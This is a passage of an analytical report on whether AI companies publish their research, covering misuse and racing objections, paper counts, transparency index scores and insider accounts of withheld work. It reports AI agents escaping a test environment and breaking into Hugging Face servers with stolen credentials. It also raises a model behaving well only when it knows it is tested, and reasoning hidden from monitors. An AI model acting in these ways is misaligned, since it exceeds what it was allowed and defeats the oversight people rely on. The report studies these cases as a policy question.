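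Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. In further analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves.

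This analysis was exploratory, and people playing a short game may not behave like AI developers. But if developers react in the same way, the effect of openness depends on whether they see competitors taking care, which they may then feel able to do themselves, or cutting corners, which they may copy.

Bostrom's objection therefore still has force against publishing training methods while companies remain free to race.

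### Rival countries

The Chinese government can read any published paper that the United States Congress can read. Cotra, who would like total research transparency, concedes that it would make the United States give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China". Transparency could also help governments or companies that might run covert projects in breach of an international agreement, because they could use everyone else's published methods and reveal none of their own. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback and expects most algorithmic progress to leak under its plan.

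Some people who want an international agreement would restrict publication for this reason. If countries had agreed not to develop a certain method, it would be inconsistent to let someone publish instructions for it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers making high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results to a verification authority before they publish. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act already makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop the publication of patent applications that affect national security.

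One reply is that rivals may get the research anyway. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people acted out a future AI race. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of them. This reflects what the players thought plausible, not how often real spies succeed. Still, a foreign intelligence service is better placed than a legislator to get a company's secrets, so in the worst case secrecy would keep the research from the public but not from the rival.

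Another reply is that methods are only part of a country's lead. Cotra mentions that the United States also has an advantage in computing power, which it would keep even if its companies published their algorithms. However, the AI Futures Project's plan would restrict computing power too.

Rivals can also share some research without much danger. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and looks for AI research that is similarly safe to share. It considers whether cooperation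 would advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. It concludes that the most suitable areas are shared protocols and ways of verifying what other countries are doing with AI.

Despite these replies, publishing training methods can still help rivals catch up sooner. Stealing a secret takes time and may fail, and a few months' delay is valuable to a government that believes it is in a close race. How much this matters depends on whether one thinks the greater danger is a rival catching up or domestic companies making a mistake that nobody outside notices.

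### The transformer and the cost of publishing

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer is the standard example of the commercial risk of publishing research. OpenAI built its GPT models on the published design, and ChatGPT made it one of Google's main competitors. Nur Ahmed and Mohamed Abdalla drew on this history in Science in July 2026 to argue that AI companies earn little from publishing and that patents protect AI methods poorly.

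Patents might fail to protect a training method, because a company has to publish the method to patent it and then has to catch anyone who copies it. That may be hard, since competitors can use the method inside their own data centres and the finished model may show no sign of it. Keeping the method secret is cheaper and probably works better.

There is a respectable economic argument for keeping research private. In the tradition that Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter, a company invests in new ideas partly because it expects to have them to itself for a while. If a law made every AI company publish its methods immediately, investors might fund less research, leading to fewer discoveries even though more papers were published.

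But Bostrom lists other reasons companies have to do research and even to publish it. Doing original research keeps their staff skilled enough to understand and use other people's. Publishing helps them recruit, especially talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Companies that share results also duplicate less work. Bostrom thought one developer's decision to be more open would plausibly speed up progress, but he could not tell whether a general rule of openness would speed it up or slow it down.

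This makes it hard to use the commercial and racing objections together. If publication cuts investment enough to slow research down, people who fear that AI is developing too fast may regard that as an advantage. (Someone could still fear that publication would make development slower and the race closer.)

Google lost some of its lead by publishing the transformer, but everyone else got a design they could study, improve and criticise. A loss to one company is not necessarily a loss to society. The commercial objection explains very well why companies don't publish voluntarily, but it is less convincing as a reason for lawmakers to leave the decision to them. Its lasting point is that a publication rule would have to cover all competitors at once to be fair.

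### Results that a company would rather not have

Requiring companies to publish every result could also leave everyone knowing less. Suppose a company suspects that its model behaves well only when it recognises that someone is testing it. If the company can keep the results private, it has good reason to run the test, because it can then fix any problem it finds. If it has to publish them, it may skip the test to avoid a damaging headline.

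The AI Futures Project itself worries that total research transparency could lead to "safety theater", in which companies do research that makes them look careful and neglect research that might make them look bad. Under a more private system, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see an embarrassing result.

Companies already have some of this incentive, since employees leak and courts can demand documents. A publication rule would strengthen it. The obvious reply is to take the choice away from the company. A regulator could require certain tests, or outsiders could run them, as the AI Futures Project's plan would allow.

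Scientific conferences could help by asking for evidence whenever a company publishes a reassuring claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which is about a leading AI conference, argues that several kinds of claim need such evidence, including claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards are adequate, and that the tests were good enough to justify releasing it. A rule like this would make it harder for a company to publish a reassuring claim if it had skipped the test.

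These remedies cover tests that somebody has already thought of, but they do little for an employee who notices something odd and wonders whether to look into it. There is a reasonable case for letting companies keep the results of such early, exploratory work private for a time, as long as they must report serious problems to someone outside the company.

### Is confidential disclosure enough?

A company could show its research to regulators or auditors but not to the public. This would avoid much of the misuse, rivalry and commercial cost, and these reviewers might see more than they would under any publication rule.

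*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the lowest, a company states only what its internal tests found. At a higher level, it might share full transcripts, which evaluators could check for bad methods or misleading results. Such transcripts can contain details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards, so no sensible law would require all of this material to be put on the internet. The company could instead remove the sensitive parts that don't affect the result, give the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, or require evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements.

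Bostrom's analysis also gives some support to confidential disclosure. He thought society could plan better if it knew what AI projects could do and what they planned to do, and that this didn't require detailed technical information. So outsiders might be able to oversee a company without reading its code.

People who review research in confidence often depend on the company's goodwill. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on the British and American government institutes that test AI models, warns that sharing some test results with institutes in other countries could damage their relationship with developers. An institute that worries about this even when sharing results with other governments may hesitate to criticise a developer in public. A non-disclosure agreement is a more direct problem, because it may prevent an evaluator who discovers something alarming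 from telling the legislators who most need to know.

A law could fix part of this by giving inspectors the right to see documents and report what they find. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* suggests that compulsory transparency could be critical even if only government officials received the information. A good inspector with full access would probably be better at deciding whether a particular model is safe to release than a thousand people who had only read a paper.

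An inspector is much less useful for deciding whether companies should build such models at all. Expertise alone can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what people want from AI and what risks they are willing to accept.

### Which objections apply to which research

Training methods face the strongest objections, and safety findings the weakest.

| Objection | Safety findings | Risk evidence | Training methods |
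|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weak, unless they show how to evade a defence | Strong for detailed tests, weak for most summaries | Strong for cheap methods that work on open-weight models |
| Racing | Weak, unless they also make models more capable | Moderate, since results show who is ahead | Strong |
| Rival countries | Usually weak | Strong for tests that involve weapons | Strong |
| Lost profits | Usually weak | Moderate, through bad publicity | Strong |
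| Avoiding embarrassing research | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Confidential disclosure is enough | Weak, since more researchers could use them | Moderate | Strong for inspecting a company, weaker for debating its direction |

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. That condition matters because some safety research also improves performance. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example. A company could call such a method a safety finding to get credit for it, or a training method to justify keeping it secret.

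Some evidence of risk is likewise safer to publish than the rest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some research on assessing dangerous abilities is of mutual interest, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. A company can often report that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon without publishing the questions and answers. Publishing even the bare result carries some risk, since Bostrom cites a simple theoretical model in which developers race harder once they can see one another's abilities. But legislators can hardly regulate an ability they don't know exists.

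Companies can also disclose part of a training method and withhold the rest. OpenAI could have announced that Astra would do more of its reasoning out of sight, and said how much harder it expected monitoring to become, without explaining how to train the model. Competitors would have benefited from learning that the idea was promising, but they would still have had to work out the method themselves. The legislators would have had most of what they needed to start asking questions.

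## Counts of papers and scores for disclosure

AI companies publish some of their research, and several groups have tried to measure how much. Some count papers, while others list facts that a company could disclose about its best model and check how many it has made public.

### Start-ups with no papers

In July 2026, Stanford professor John Ioannidis, known for his work on unreliable medical research, and his colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv about 317 AI companies, each worth more than $1 billion. They found 2,077 papers led by the companies' own staff. More than half of the companies had led none, and OpenAI received nearly 40% of all citations.

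The number of companies without papers is less alarming than it sounds, because many AI start-ups build products on models that somebody else trained. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot may have no research to publish, but it is counted the same way as a company that does important research and keeps it secret.

Ioannidis had earlier helped make a similar count for health-care start-ups. Healthcare Dive reported that the researchers did not want start-ups to divert too much effort into writing papers. But they argued that showing data confidentially to investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community", at least when a product will affect patients' health. The same argument applies fairly well to a handful of frontier developers, but badly to most of the other three hundred companies.

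Ioannidis and colleagues also left out Google, which is not a start-up. An older study that included Google shows that this makes a big difference. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for a shared paper according to how many of its authors came from each institution, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

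| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (including DeepMind) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Google wrote 63% of the companies' papers and received 58% of their citations, while OpenAI received 15% of the citations. Without Google, OpenAI's share of citations rises to 35%, which is close to what Ioannidis and colleagues found. OpenAI therefore dominates their sample partly because of which companies they compared it with. Their results are good evidence about start-ups but can't show how much the AI industry as a whole publishes.

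### Does a blog post count?

Ioannidis and colleagues did not count blog posts either. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot of research on their own websites, and some of it never appears anywhere else. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research, so they had to collect the company's work from its website.

Anthropic's apparent importance depends on which publications are counted. In the Ioannidis ranking by citations, Anthropic came seventh, behind companies such as Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis. In Strauss and colleagues' data, which included research posts, Anthropic received more citations for its safety work than any of the six universities did.

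People disagree about whether a blog post should count as publication. Critics object that no independent referee reads it first, that the company can choose the most flattering experiments and rewrite the page later, and that no editor will ask for missing data. Defenders reply that peer review takes months in a field that changes within weeks, and that a post can contain as much detail as a paper. They add that preprints also appear before peer review, and nobody proposes leaving those out of the counts.

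For oversight, a publication's content matters more than its format. OpenAI presented its GPT-4 report as a technical paper but left out how it had built the model. A blog post that explains an experiment properly and links to the code gives outsiders much more to examine. Posts are also easier for journalists and legislators to read. Their main weakness is that databases often omit them, so other researchers may miss them.

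Counting blog posts gives a two-page note the same weight as a fifty-page paper. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, so even a count that includes blog posts leaves out some of the documents that matter most to a regulator.

### Who gets the citations

Of the 9,439 papers, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "alignment" and "oversight", then had a language model check the results and sort the papers by topic. Universities contributed to 795 of these papers and companies to 383.

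Companies had far more influence than these numbers suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Across all the generative AI research, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%, even after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic. Companies also devoted slightly more of their papers to safety, 16% compared with 12% at the universities.

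These figures have some large gaps. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to be missing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. They had only an earlier version, with no citations recorded. Adding the paper would raise OpenAI's citation total by more than 70%. They also did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's count is probably too low.

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which can be unrelated to how much it reveals. Someone who uses GPT-4 in an experiment will usually cite OpenAI's report on it, however little the report discloses. Still, the pattern supports part of the argument for publication. Academics who study AI safety rely heavily on what a few companies choose to write about, so a subject those companies avoid may get less attention everywhere.

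### Risks after release

Strauss and colleagues think companies are avoiding research on the harms that appear once people start using a product. They searched for papers on eight related subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and how models influence people's behaviour. Only 4% of company papers mentioned any of them.

Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper. The gap was widest for medicine (53 university papers to 9 company papers) and misinformation (53 to 8). It was much smaller for accuracy (28 to 24), which includes models making things up. One would expect this if commercial interests guide the choice of subject, since customers complain about wrong answers.

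Strauss and colleagues found six company papers and sixteen university papers on behaviour, a category that covered flattery, persuasion and addiction. None dealt with addiction or with the relationships people form with chatbots. By then, families had sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the whole database examined how companies moderate and filter their products' output.

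Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company that publishes evidence of harm may give its critics material for a lawsuit. They also blame a preoccupation with distant catastrophes. Neither explanation is entirely convincing, because universities, which have no chatbot sales to protect, hardly did better. Only 6% of their papers covered these subjects. A simpler explanation for the universities' low share is that they lack data. Researchers studying how people become attached to a chatbot would ideally have records of real conversations, which the companies own.

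The search probably also missed some relevant work, because a paper counted as research on behaviour only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "addictive", "persuasive" or "sycophancy". A paper on "emotional dependence" would not have qualified. The data also end in March 2025, so they cannot show whether the lawsuits led companies to publish more.

A low count also doesn't mean that companies ignore these harms. They monitor their products all the time and may know a great deal about the harms they cause. Outsiders are in much the same position whether a company never studied a harm or kept its research to itself, but the remedy is different. If the company has already done the research, a regulator only has to ask for it; otherwise, somebody has to do it.

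### Writing papers together

Academics can also learn about company research by working on it with company researchers. To measure how often this happens, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected every paper from 2021 to 2025 in the artificial intelligence category of arXiv, the free server where most AI researchers post their preprints. They had a language model sort the papers by the authors' employers, and it was right on 93 of the 100 papers checked.

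The proportion of papers with authors from both universities and companies is a poor measure of collaboration, because big teams are more likely to include both by chance. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore compared the real proportion with the one they would expect if authors teamed up at random. Let $p_A$ be the share of authors who work at universities and $p_I$ the share who work at companies. If everyone belongs to one group or the other, the chance that a team of $k$ people includes both is

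$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p_A)^k - (1-p_I)^k.$$

Suppose that 80% of authors are academics and 20% work for companies. A random team of five would then have a 67% chance of including both. If 20% of real five-author papers included both, the collaboration score would be 0.20 divided by 0.67, or about 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that academics and company employees collaborated as often as chance predicts.

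The real scores were typically between 0.23 and 0.37. Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't classify 37% of the papers from 2025, so they examined samples of unclassified papers by hand and estimated the rest. This raised the scores to between 0.33 and 0.47. They suggest that the cost of computing power may be keeping the two groups apart, though they didn't test this.

The low level isn't very surprising, because researchers mostly write with nearby colleagues, so almost any two groups of institutions would score below 1. It is more informative that the score didn't rise in five years, apart from a modest increase in research on how people interact with computers. Still, universities and companies do work together a lot. By Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted estimate, 28% of the AI papers of 2025 had authors from both.

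"Industry" here means every company whose staff post AI papers, from Google to a small medical software firm, so the score can't show whether academics are working with frontier developers on their most advanced models. Strauss and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They found "surprisingly little" joint work between the five companies and six universities they studied.

### More papers, less disclosure

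Maganur and Kejriwal counted 12,520 AI papers on arXiv in 2021 and 44,832 in 2025, which, taken alone, might suggest that AI research had never been more open. Submissions have also kept growing across the whole server, which covers other subjects such as physics and mathematics. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's managers reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice the monthly number two years earlier. They were worried about "thin papers of narrow scope", partly because AI makes papers so quick to write, and from 1 October they limited each person to two submissions a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

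These totals are almost useless for judging how open the frontier developers are, because those companies write so few of the papers. By Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted estimate, companies of all kinds working without universities wrote 9% of the AI papers of 2025. If five frontier developers had each withheld 100 papers that year, the missing 500 would have equaled about four days' worth of AI papers on arXiv, too few for anyone watching the total to notice.

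A company can also publish more while disclosing less about its models. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) describes the reaction to the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin warned that releasing so many proofs at once could disrupt research and discourage young mathematicians.

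The 722 manuscripts are about eleven times as many as the papers Strauss and colleagues credited to OpenAI over more than five years, and about a third as many as Ioannidis and colleagues found for all 317 start-ups. If the next count includes them, OpenAI will appear to have become much more open, although the manuscripts contain nothing about how it trains its models.

Counts can mislead in the other direction too. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits the reports that Google had become stricter about what its researchers could publish. But the number also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no similar reason to hold back. Over the same period, Maganur and Kejriwal found that purely academic AI papers increased by 54%. The drop is therefore weak evidence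 of secrecy at Google, and may only mean that OpenAlex hadn't yet indexed all the papers from 2024.

Checking whether companies still disclose particular facts gives better evidence. The 2026 AI Index, for example, found that parameter counts and dataset sizes were missing for several of the largest models.

Outsiders can do a surprising amount with these two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the computing power needed to train a language model is

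$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. From this, someone could estimate what the training cost, how much energy it used and whether the model is covered by a law that applies above a certain amount of computing power. When a company withholds both numbers, outsiders have to guess, as they did with GPT-4.

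### A hundred questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a more thorough attempt to check what companies disclose. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT spent a year preparing.

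The team asks 100 questions about each company and its flagship model, and gives a point for each one the company has answered adequately in public. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its design, its risks and who tested it before release. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards, including how many people use the model, which government contracts are the largest and whether the company protects whistleblowers.

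The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own transparency reports. The team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. An AI agent helped search for information, and the researchers checked everything it found.

The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Six companies have appeared in all three editions:

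| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

### Did companies really become less transparent?

Members of the team announced the results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Its title is stronger than the averages can support, because the team changed its methods between every pair of editions.

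In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports, and they gave credit for anything newly disclosed in them. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which explains much of that year's 21-point rise. The reports were public, so the gain in transparency was real, but it came partly from the researchers' persistence and didn't necessarily mean that companies had changed their habits.

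For 2025 the team rewrote the questions and made several of them harder. The team now asks for the five largest sources of several kinds of training data, including licensed data and data generated by other AI models. It also asks separately about the mix of languages and the mix of subjects. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points. A clean comparison would require scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 questions.

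The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points, compared with 17 for all companies. Harder questions could account for some or all of that 6-point fall.

That smaller average combines very different results, though. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, improved a lot. The other seven companies' scores all fell, by nearly 15 points on average. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18, and Meta from 60 to 31. These declines matter more than IBM's gain to anyone worried about frontier AI, because IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models and so has less to lose by explaining how it makes its own.

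Other evidence of a decline doesn't depend on the scores. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked whether it had broken a public commitment. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and estimated the energy use and carbon emissions. Wan and colleagues note that it gave none of these figures for its 2025 model.

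Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's summary of its own work, 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the researchers in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies score considerably higher when they put effort into the process, so some of the lost points may reflect paperwork that companies didn't do, although a company that stops answering researchers' questions has still become less transparent in the ordinary sense.

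This evidence makes it likely that several leading developers became less transparent between 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't show that transparency across the industry fell by anything like 17 points. The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, whose developers have all released newer models since.

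### What the companies leave out

The low scores are concentrated in a few subjects. Stanford HAI says the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects society. Ten of the thirteen companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in building their models. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, received no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

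Companies are more forthcoming about tests, and most report a wide range of results on their models' abilities and risks. But they often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and none adequately discloses how much the test questions overlap with the training data. If a model was trained on the answers, its score partly measures memory. A legislator who reads that a new model did well on a safety test can't easily tell whether this happened.

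Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five big members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, publishing a ranking may help set a minimum for disclosure without encouraging companies to go far beyond it.

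The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank planning to build a product on a company's model has good reason to ask where the training data came from, and it can choose another supplier if it doesn't like the answer. People who use a free chatbot have much less bargaining power. This difference may explain the high scores. That is a guess, but it fits the results on the questions about what went into the model, where the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others.

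### Open weights and secretive companies

Readers can also use the index to test the common assumption that a company is open if anyone can download its models. The five companies that released the weights of their flagship models averaged 50 points, while the eight that did not averaged 35.

However, the whole advantage comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average for the closed companies. These three are also much more influential, since far more people build on their models.

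Publishing a model's weights doesn't answer most of the index's questions, such as what risks the staff considered or how many people use the model. IBM was the only one of the thirteen companies to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to let outsiders such as auditors inspect it directly.

OpenAI's score is for o3, whose weights it did not release, so OpenAI got no credit for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Those models would have gained points for their weights and architecture, but few for training data.

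### Research that nobody wrote up

Outsiders can't tell from a count of papers what share of its findings a company has published. If a company has published 60 papers, its researchers may have made 70 discoveries worth reporting or 7,000. One company could be almost completely open and another almost completely secret, even if their publication lists were identical.

Knowing the total wouldn't be enough either, because some findings matter far more than others. If OpenAI had published its plan for Astra's reasoning before training the model, its paper count would have gone up by one. For a legislator deciding whether to protect readable reasoning, that paper might have been more useful than the 722 manuscripts on mathematics.

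The Transparency Index avoids part of this problem because the team decides in advance what a company ought to disclose. But each question is worth one point, so a company gets as much credit for reporting its water use as for describing its architecture in detail. The team also asks mostly about models that a company has already released. It does ask whether the company has published a roadmap for future products and how it divides computing power among its teams, and good answers would give outsiders some idea of where its research is heading. But a company could miss both points and still score 98 while using a far more powerful model internally without outsiders knowing.

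Intarcia Therapeutics, the most valuable company in the study of health start-ups, shows what a count of papers can miss. It was worth $5.5 billion and had published six papers on its diabetes treatment. The American drug regulator then rejected its plan for manufacturing the device that delivered the drug. Healthcare Dive reported that Intarcia would not explain why or say what it intended to do about it. A count of its papers would have been six both before and after the rejection.

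## What people inside the companies report

Outsiders can count the papers an AI company publishes, but to learn about research it left unpublished, they mostly have to rely on people who have worked there. Some of these people have talked to journalists, usually anonymously, and a few have spoken openly.

Their complaints go back several years. In early 2024, about a year after Google tightened its publication rules, Albergotti reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy". Later accounts give more detail about what companies hold back and how.

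### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the main changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

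A six-month embargo only delays a paper, but a company could finish training a model with a new design and start selling it before the paper on that design came out.

The scientists also made a more serious claim, reported in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work revealing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Its reason for protecting a competitor is less obvious than its reason for hiding its own failures, but it might fear that OpenAI would publish Google's weaknesses in return. If the claim is true, it weakens Cotra's hope that researchers at competing companies will speak up about one another, since their employers may not let them.

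DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. As Nolan summarizes the reply, the company neither confirmed nor denied the embargo.

Seven sources are fairly good evidence that a rule exists, because any of the many people it applies to could have come across it, but they are poor evidence of how often the company uses it. If 700 researchers each submitted a paper and DeepMind blocked 1% of them, seven people could report a blocked paper. But a journalist might also find only seven if DeepMind had blocked half the papers and most of the other authors were afraid to talk. DeepMind could settle the matter by publishing how many papers its staff submitted for review, how many it delayed or refused, and why.

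DeepMind's new publication rules may have hurt its recruitment, but the evidence is weak. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where technical staff work. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the company less attractive, but current and former staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of the people who had left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which people leaving mainly over secrecy would be unlikely to choose.

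### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people close to the situation, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as replacing jobs. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR.

Other outlets made Cunningham's criticism sound harsher than Wired's quotation supports. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says the team was already "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes Futurism, which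 used the word "propaganda". All these articles relied on Wired, so they don't independently confirm the story.

The message itself is fairly credible. Cunningham was leaving in frustration, which may have coloured his view, but he was writing to colleagues who knew the team's work and could have contradicted him.

OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. Both this and the complaint could be true, since a team can study more subjects while publishing fewer unwelcome results. According to Gizmodo, the economists' manager reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for managing political crises. The team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The reporting line creates a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone suppressed a study or that the published figure is wrong.

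Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has a less sinister explanation for similar problems. When he left in 2024, he wrote publicly that the company's publishing constraints had "become too much". He said OpenAI was so prominent that people there reviewed its publications from many angles. If lawyers, security staff and press officers can each object to a paper, few controversial papers will survive, even if nobody intends to censor them. As Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI also broke up his team, which had included an economic research group.

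To tell whether OpenAI holds back economic research out of caution or bias, outsiders would need a list of the studies its economists completed. If the economists had finished ten studies with good news about AI and ten with bad news, and OpenAI had published nine of the favorable studies and three of the unfavorable ones, it would be hard to believe that quality alone explained the difference. If outsiders have no such list, the company can offer a plausible reason for each missing paper.

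### Safety research that stays inside

Companies have less commercial reason to keep safety findings secret, but they seem to keep some of them secret too. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong forum post, collects several accounts of this. Its author was confident that frontier developers keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and warned that "many benign explanations exist and may well suffice".

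A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* suggested that companies may not want to publish their work on scalable oversight by default because the same methods can help make models more capable. Scalable oversight, which makes up much of the companies' safety research, means ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too long or difficult to check directly. In reply, someone proposed that a trusted intermediary could help decide which details were safe to share.

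Research may also go unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as a failed experiment or researchers moving on before writing it up. OpenAI started its alignment blog partly to publish work like this.

The post is therefore decent evidence that unpublished safety research exists, but very weak evidence that companies are hiding bad news. A single example from Anthropic could be much more informative, because the company said in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research. If that commitment still stands, an employee could show that Anthropic had broken it by identifying a finished study the company had decided not to publish.

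### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired them both and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

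OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave few details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were.

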